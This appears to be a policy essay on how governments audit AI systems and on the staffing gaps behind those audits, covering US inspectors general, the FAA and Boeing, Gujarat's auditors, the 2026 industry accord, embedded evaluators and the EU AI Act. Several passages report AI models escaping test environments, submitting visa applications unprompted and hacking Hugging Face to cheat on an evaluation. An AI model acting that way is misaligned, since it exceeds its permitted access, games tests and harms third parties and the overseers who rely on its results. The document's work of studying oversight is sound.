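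Checking documents exposes neglect much better than it confirms good work. If an agency can't produce a record of an authorization or a test, the work probably didn't happen, or at least nobody can rely on it. The inspector general's finding on Agriculture's 73 systems is therefore fairly solid, but the seven with complete files could be excellent or barely examined.

An agency can often close an inspector general's recommendation by producing another document. Agriculture promised an impact-assessment template with a regulation requiring its use, a review of its policies, a checklist for technology purchases, and a process for reviewing authorizations when a system gains AI. The inspector general will accept a copy of each document, or evidence of the policy review, as final action. The agency doesn't have to show that any of the 73 systems has since passed a security assessment.

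The purchasing checklist will ask officials to confirm that a proposed AI use is in the inventory and that someone has determined its impact. An official could tick both boxes without reading the impact assessment. The chief AI officer can refuse a purchase based on the checklist. But the checklist won't catch a free chatbot that an employee opens in a browser, and it may miss AI that a vendor adds to software the department already owns.

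Documents are still a sensible place for auditors to start. An auditor who tested every model would be doing the agency's job, probably with less knowledge of how staff use the models. GAO officials, who summed up their approach as "Show me, don't just tell me," told Military Times that oversight depends on "a paper trail that an independent third party can follow."

Auditors can also learn a lot without testing a model by comparing an agency's filings with evidence produced for other purposes. The VA's inspectors discovered the clinical use of chatbots by reading prompts that staff had written to help one another. GAO found AI tools missing from the IRS inventory by reading other documents and questioning the officials responsible. This kind of evidence helps because an official filling in a form has some reason to make it look complete, while the employees sharing prompts were only trying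 to save time.

Some published results would be easy to check directly. The VA reports 98.12 percent accuracy for a tool that fills in parts of a form about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and says the tool has helped with more than 181,000 forms. If the figure means that 98.12 percent of forms are correct, about 3,400 contain an error. An inspector could draw 500 forms at random and compare them with the veterans' records. If the true error rate is 1.88 percent, the sample should contain about nine faulty forms. Finding 30 would be strong evidence that the published figure is wrong. The inspector would need to understand the claims and a little statistics, but would not need data-centre chips.

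The VA's inspectors used Copilot Chat, one of the two chatbots they criticised the VA for leaving unsupervised, to go through interview transcripts and documents for their own report. They used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then compared the output with the originals. These were roughly the precautions they wanted clinicians to have. They concluded that their use of the chatbot wasn't high-impact because the AI was not the main basis for their decisions.

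Another weakness of audits that rely on written requirements is that the requirements can disappear. By the time the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development and Operations* (2025) came out, a January 2025 executive order had rescinded most of the rules that applied to the department's AI, so the inspectors published an overview of the technology and the department's policies instead. During GAO's work on the IRS, from April 2024 to March 2026, the White House revoked one executive order on AI, OMB replaced its memos, and the IRS rewrote its own policy twice. A test of whether a model flags honest taxpayers would have stayed relevant through these changes, at least for as long as the IRS kept the same model.

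However, inspectors general are losing the staff they need for testing. FedScoop reports that federal inspector-general offices have shrunk by nearly 1,500 staff since 2024, including more than 110 at Homeland Security. That department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, has also told Congress that the department's leaders blocked access to information. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut another 85 full-time posts from Cuffari's office, which the White House concedes would reduce the office's capacity for oversight. The proposal would also save $8.1 million by ending contracts for work such as cybersecurity testing, digital forensics and data analysis, some of the skills the office would need to examine an AI system itself.

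## Handing the checks to companies and outside assessors

An agency that can't hire enough testers can leave testing to the company that built the system, which already has the engineers and equipment, or to an outside assessor, which the company often hires. The agency then sets the requirements, decides which tests to do itself, and reads reports on the rest.

This saves a lot of staff time, and a good report can be a sound basis for a decision. But the agency still needs expertise to use one. To decide which tests to keep, its staff must know which parts of the system are risky, and they often learn that from the company. They can challenge a report's conclusion only if they understand the method or can repeat some of the work. The invented agency's engineers could easily read a report on every system, but they would mostly find the faults disclosed in the reports.

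### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before the airliner can carry passengers. The FAA has long let private "designees" do part of this work. Since 2009 Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of employees paid by Boeing makes findings on the FAA's behalf. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the unit. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's unit.

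The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines mounted further forward. To make it handle like older 737s, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as an extension of an existing system that would rarely activate. During flight testing, Boeing engineers increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

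In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. An auditor who checked only for that would have passed the aircraft. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing aircraft model, and communication gaps made this worse.

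The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit didn't give its members enough independence from the company. FAA engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing struggled to balance their own certification work with supervising the unit. The two duties competed for their time, as in the multitask model, though the inspector general put more weight on poor guidance and management than on staff numbers. The FAA had the legal authority to examine any part of the design, but its engineers didn't fully use that authority on MCAS, partly because Boeing's description of the system gave them little reason to.

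### What the FAA changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing appoints to the unit, and managers who pressure them can face penalties. For critical design features, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the safety findings.

By the time of the 2021 audit, the FAA had addressed many of the problems, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Gates's *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (2021) reported that the inspector general still thought "much work remains". The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, and the inspector general's website lists two as open. One is to update the FAA's rule on changed products to cover new technology. That gap is close to the weakness that let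 the FAA misjudge MCAS.

The FAA also took back some of the final checks. From 2019 its own inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, a job it had left to Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing's workers hadn't put back the bolts that held it. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. He sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories. The missing bolts were a manufacturing fault, so the accident doesn't show that the reforms to design certification failed, but it does show that the FAA had to learn much the same lesson about checking Boeing's work directly again five years later. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks.

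The FAA never gave up delegation, and it has good reasons to keep it. Dan Elwell, its acting head in 2019, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. GAO had estimated in 2004 that designees did more than 90 percent of certification activities. Flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA delegated this way, and the inspector general's office begins its own summary by crediting the agency with an excellent safety record. An international panel of aviation regulators that reviewed the MAX's certification concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the agency stays engaged.

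The crashes give me no reason to doubt that most delegated findings are sound. But delegation in aviation has support that AI oversight mostly lacks. The FAA has detailed technical standards, built up over decades, and can refuse to certify an aircraft. Independent investigators examine every serious crash and publish the cause, so a bad finding tends to be discovered eventually, though people may die first.

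### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside assessors can be more independent than a company's own staff, but that depends largely on who hires them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, which oversees about 20,000 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

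Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them.

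The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced "back-checks", typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

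Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average emissions in the reformed group were also 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most severe punishment if auditors reported honestly.

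The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated them. If each reading had a 20 percent chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented ten would have about an 11 percent chance of escaping every check. The reform also didn't improve coverage, as around 30 percent of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a given year.

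AI evaluations are harder to repeat than pollution readings, and there are far fewer qualified evaluators to assign at random. But the conflict of interest is the same, as it was for the auditors under New York City's hiring law. The Gujarat regulator also didn't need its own laboratory for the back-checks, because the colleges did them.

### A one-page accord

In the United States, the main federal arrangement for outside checks on AI developers is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Microsoft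 and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Its text leaves open whether the steps could later become law. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so signing may change little at the more careful firms.

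The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
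| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company could meet every one of these dates without anyone having tested a model. The auditor may start a month before the standards exist and has no deadline for finishing. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so it may well have no audit to read. A serious audit does take time to set up, and a first meeting in January could still be useful for deciding what the auditor should examine.

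Monitoring is also thin. ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. With the December dates, the task force can ask whether each company has hired an auditor, but it would need technical staff to judge the audit. In October the task force had no budget or statutory authority, and CAISSI, the obvious place to find such staff, is small and has no power over developers. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also has only 120 days. Counted from its first meeting on October 15, that period ends on February 12, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' dates.

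The government can still put pressure on the companies in other ways. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, as a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. That investigation is backed by legal powers, which the accord is not.

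### What California and New York receive

Two state laws do impose duties on developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large developers, which train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also send summaries to that office of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

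New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes much the same approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Because developers write their own frameworks, a developer that makes specific commitments can expose itself to more liability than one that makes vague commitments. Suppose one company promises two weeks of outside testing for every new model, and another promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model after three days of internal tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The public can at least compare the two promises, and a customer or reporter may ask the second company why it promised so little.

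If ten developers each sent four summaries a year, one well-trained official could read all 40, but checking whether they were right would be much harder. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to test a model, and legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have required independent audits from 2030. The law also doesn't specify how many people must read the reports or what they must know about AI, and the office usually deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York's law creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. That department's experience is with banks and insurers, but it knows how to examine reluctant companies.

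### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have gone further than the law requires by letting outside evaluators see their internal work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave equipment, office space and access to its internal tools to six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its own risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

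This kind of access can correct a misleading public statement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but an official who had read only the public version would have had no reason to question it.

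Redactions limit what anyone else can check. METR has dealt with this partly by telling readers whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's reviewers read five passages that were missing from Anthropic's public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having to trust the company alone.

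Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which also partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Anthropic's models. This is a much closer commercial tie than METR's, and readers of an Accenture evaluation should know about it.

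SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a month before the arrangement began, that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which seems the hardest point to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors work for an agency that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish a warning.

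OpenAI followed in November 2026 with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI had supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, so the main change is closer and more continuous access. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four assessors can notice more than one can, especially if they use different methods. But a delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime, and a problem outside every agreed scope may go unassessed.

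### Licensing the auditors

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make outside audits compulsory. According to Transformer, the draft would move the government's testing centre out of NIST, authorise $100 million for the centre, and have it license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

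By July 2026 the representatives hadn't introduced the bill, and it had lost most of its Democratic support because of a provision overriding state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, developers might have a federal auditor but fewer duties to the states.

The government could presumably withdraw the licence of an auditor whose work was poor. But Gujarat's auditors also needed certification, and it did little good while plants could choose a lenient auditor and nobody repeated the readings. The centre would need enough skilled staff to recheck some audits, so licensing would reduce the number of tests the government has to run itself but not eliminate them.

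| Arrangement | Who pays for the check | Who chooses the checker | Who may publish | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification unit | Boeing | Boeing, now with FAA approval | Findings go to the FAA | The FAA, which can refuse or ground an aircraft |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Report goes to the plant and regulator | The regulator, which can close a plant |
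| Gujarat, experiment | A central pool | Random assignment | Report goes to the plant and regulator | The regulator, which can close a plant |
| 2026 accord | Probably the company | The company | Not specified | The company and its board |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The company | No outside checker required | The company, with redactions | The state, mainly through fines |
| METR at Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, with some redactions | Anthropic |
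| OpenAI's assessors | Depends on the agreement | OpenAI | The assessors, with redactions and possible delays | OpenAI |
| Draft federal licensing | Probably the company | Probably the company, from licensed auditors | Depends on the final bill | The company; the government could discipline the auditor |

Among the AI arrangements, the embedded assessors have the best access and the clearest right to publish, but they cannot stop a release. The states can impose fines but may have no one who can tell when a fine is due. A state could narrow that gap fairly cheaply by reading the developer's reports alongside METR's, which cover the same models but don't come from the company. European conformity assessment also leaves many checks to companies, but public authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market.

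## Duties without ready supervisors or standards: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities the power to act on a bad result, a power that evaluators inside AI companies lack. But many of the authorities and technical rules the Act depends on are late. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that filter job applicants or identify people by their faces, and AI that keeps a medical device safe.

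According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), the Act follows EU product law rather than making a public authority evaluate and authorise each system before sale. The company shows that its system meets the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the same mark used on toys and kettles.

Suppose a vendor wants to sell a program that scores CVs. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Before anyone can check that properly, Europe needs several things:

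- A technical standard that explains how to test such a program. If the vendor follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, the law presumes that the program complies with the requirements the standard covers.
- A national market surveillance authority that can demand the vendor's file and order the program off the market.
- An independent assessment body, for systems that need an outside check before sale. A CV program doesn't need one, because biometric systems are the only stand-alone high-risk systems that may require it.
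- Staff at the authority who can tell from the file whether the vendor's test was any good.

### When one part is late

Without a standard, the vendor chooses its own test. It might report that its scores matched recruiters' past decisions 95 percent of the time, which would be a poor result if the recruiters had been biased. An inspector would then have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

The Act's transparency rules, which cover chatbots and deepfakes, began to apply in August 2026. The week they took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark hadn't designated its national supervisor, which left people with nowhere to complain.

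The delays also make each other worse, because late standards send companies to assessment bodies that may not exist yet. The maker of a biometric system may assess itself if it follows recognised standards, but if none exist, it has to go to an independent body. A country can't approve such bodies until it has an authority to do so.

Even with everything else in place, an authority without skilled staff will mostly just collect forms. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on fundamental rights and notify the authority of the results. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has drafted a compulsory template and plans to turn it into an automated online tool. This should make the assessments easier to compare, but it could also make them very quick to fill in. Only someone who knows how the AI system works will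 notice a wrong answer.

### The old dates and the new ones

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Member states name their authorities | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
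| Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Unchanged |

The omnibus cites the late standards and the late authorities as reasons for the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month the two bodies also agreed to speed up their work, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the omnibus still described the standards as delayed, and the only deadline it gave the Commission for supporting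 measures was "in due time". It did set a date of September 2, 2027 for guidance on monitoring a system after sale, which leaves companies three months to use the guidance before the first high-risk duties apply.

The omnibus also includes a temporary fix for the shortage of assessment bodies. Bodies that already check products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so these bodies will need full approval under the AI Act by then.

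### Nine countries out of 27

Each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the assessment bodies. By mid-June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine had named both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a tracker run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Another 12 had named one, announced a choice or drafted a law, and six had named none. The European Commission warns in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it can take governments that miss the deadline to court. But when enforcement began in August, the Commission was still reminding governments, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), to designate their authorities properly and give them adequate resources.

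An authority can exist in law without having anyone to run tests. Ireland was among the first countries to be formally ready, with about 15 authorities by September 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Germany's bill is more centralised, giving most of the work to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks. The agency would also host a centre of AI expertise for other authorities.

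The two designs use scarce specialists differently. If each country hired a hypothetical 30 AI engineers, an even split would give each Irish authority two, while Germany could put all 30 in one place. Two engineers can read a file and question a vendor, but they would struggle to run a serious test when one was away. Ireland's approach has the advantage of sector knowledge, since a medicines regulator knows far more than a telecoms regulator about how a diagnostic tool can hurt patients. The Irish authorities could also share one team of engineers.

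These authorities will have duties besides inspection. Ahern writes that the Act expects member states to promote innovation, guide companies through the rules, supervise them and enforce the law. Each country must also take part in a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials help companies test new systems before sale. Sandboxes in finance took a lot of staff time and helped only a few firms. An authority with two engineers could easily use most of their time helping companies that volunteered, leaving little time to inspect companies that would rather avoid attention.

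### Seventy-one people in Brussels

The Commission's AI Office directly supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, so their oversight doesn't have to wait for national authorities. The omnibus did not change the office's powers over these models. It can evaluate them, demand information and require a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

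Much of the AI Office works on things other than enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Two handle safety and compliance, and the other four work on robotics and research, innovation policy, health, and AI "for societal good". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. The difference could reflect vacancies or a different way of counting.

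The safety and compliance units have 71 people in total, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for general-purpose models alone. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate may be high.

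The UK AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The AI Office can hire only experts who are EU citizens and will move to Brussels, which shrinks an already small pool of candidates. The EU has power over developers that Britain lacks, but it has fewer testers.

The omnibus will add to the AI Office's work by making the office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority suspects a violation in one of these systems, the office must say within four months whether it will act. The omnibus also provides for "adequate resources" for the office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money is not guaranteed. The office can at least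 recover the cost of an investigation from a company that breaks these rules, and it can appoint outside experts.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with the riskiest models received extra questions. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the omnibus rules on AI systems, a company may decline a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, while a request by formal decision is compulsory. If the term means the same for models, the office began with its mildest option, which is normal for a regulator opening a file.

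In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. On September 11, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall and described the Act as "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The spokesman also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the high-risk duties won't apply for another year or more.

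Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act mainly governs models that a company places on the European market, and a model still under test may not be on any market.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. That month, an open letter from Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The Commission apparently hadn't gone that far yet. Four months is a short time for a regulator to finish a major case, so it's too early to call this weak enforcement. But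 while a few lawyers are enough to ask the questions, the Commission will need its testers to check the answers.

### What OpenAI sends to Brussels

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary and explains how to meet the Act's duties. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires several documents.

| What OpenAI provides | When | What the AI Office would need to check it |
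|---|---|---|
| A framework with its risk limits and safeguards | Within five business days of confirming it | Experts who can judge the limits, and records of how OpenAI applied them |
| A report on each model's risks, tests and results | Normally by the model's release | The model, the test tasks, computing power and engineers |
| Technical documentation, including the computing power used in training | On request | Training logs or records from the data centre |
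| Reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Logs from OpenAI and from the victim |

The model report is the most useful of these for a tester. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five is too few to reveal most problems. If the model cheated in 10 percent of its runs, five random runs would have a 59 percent chance of showing no cheating.

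The AI Office can ask for more runs, and with 50 the chance of missing the cheating falls to about half a percent. But if a report covers 20 evaluations and an engineer needs half an hour to read each run, reading 50 runs from each evaluation would take 500 hours, or about a third of their working year. The company would also have drawn the samples itself, and the office would have to run the model, not just read samples, to learn whether it would behave worse with better prompts or more time.

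The open letter similarly complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the problem is worse for AI agents, because overseeing them takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide.

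The office can learn about some false reports without testing anything, because people who work with AI companies can report violations to it through a secure channel. An employee who knows that a test went badly could save the engineers weeks of work, but the office can't plan its inspections around people coming forward.

### Would empty certificates have been worse?

The European Parliament backed the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Supporters argue that companies need the standards before the duties start, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes as one of the reasons for the delay. If the duties had started in August 2026, the CV vendor would have had to sign a declaration of conformity without an agreed test to base it on, and in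 many countries nobody could have checked it. Buyers might have trusted the CE mark anyway. That would have been worse than having no mark, because an employer who sees no mark may at least ask how the vendor tested the program.

Opponents of the delay worry that governments and companies will use the extra time to do nothing. Most governments missed their own deadline for naming authorities when the high-risk date was still August 2026, so the pressure of an earlier date hadn't worked very well, but removing it could make things worse. A finance minister choosing between AI inspectors and nurses this year will find it easier to put off the inspectors if their main job starts in December 2027.

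The 16-month postponement also lets more systems avoid the high-risk rules. The rules don't cover a system that was on the market before they apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling its CV program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely. This exemption gives vendors a reason to avoid major improvements, though it may not last long for many systems because most software changes often. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

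Missing standards justify postponement much better than missing authorities do. A vendor can't follow a standard that doesn't exist, but a government can name an authority and hire engineers before the standards are ready. Those engineers could spend 2027 learning to test hiring tools and commenting on the draft standards. The omnibus allowed more time for both problems without making any of it depend on governments hiring people.

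According to Lawfare, the Commission's original proposal tied the start of the duties to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final law also dropped that link and set fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and don't reward anyone for finishing a standard slowly. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

### What happened with data protection

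Europe had a similar problem with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018 after two years' notice. It required governments to give their data-protection authorities the staff and money they needed. *GDPR in Practice* (2024), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, drew on interviews with 70 people from authorities in all 27 member states. It found that many authorities still lacked resources and that dealing with complaints left them little time for investigations of their own. The AI Act also requires governments to give national authorities adequate resources.

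Ireland's data protection authority matters most, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. It grew from about 30 staff in 2014 to around 250 a decade later. It first fined a large technology company in December 2020, two and a half years after the GDPR began to apply, when it fined Twitter €450,000. By January 2025 its fines came to about €3.5 billion, well over half of all GDPR fines in Europe by the law firm DLA Piper's count.

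More staff probably helped, but staffing doesn't explain everything. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that Spain's authority had a smaller budget than Ireland's and had produced ten times as many draft decisions in major cross-border cases. The Irish authority disputed the group's account, and its cases may have been harder. In 2023 the Irish authority proposed no fine for Meta over sending Europeans' data to the United States. The board of European data-protection authorities overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion. A shortage of staff can't explain the Irish proposal, because officials there had already done the investigation.

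The AI Act avoids part of this problem by giving the Commission, rather than one small country, authority over the largest models, but like the GDPR it relies on national authorities for hiring tools and most other high-risk systems. The Irish case gives some support to opponents of the postponement, since much of the growth in staff and nearly all the large fines came after the GDPR's duties had started. It also suggests that the first few years of enforcement will be weak whenever they begin. If governments wait until December 2027 to start hiring, those years will run to about 2030.

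## What helps a small agency examine systems

Governments can hire before a duty takes effect. Several groups have estimated what this would cost the US testing centre, and most of the estimates are several times its present budget. An agency that can't wait for the money can still choose its tests better, and legislators can give it orders it has the staff to carry out.

### What a bigger testing centre would cost

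The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the centre to 80 to 150 technical staff. This would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The plan includes a secure computing facility, because some tests require the model's weights and a foreign state might steal them from an ordinary data centre. The cluster could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 chips, but it would have to be cut off from outside networks and able to withstand hacking by a hostile government. The Federation expects reaching full capacity to take more than 18 months.

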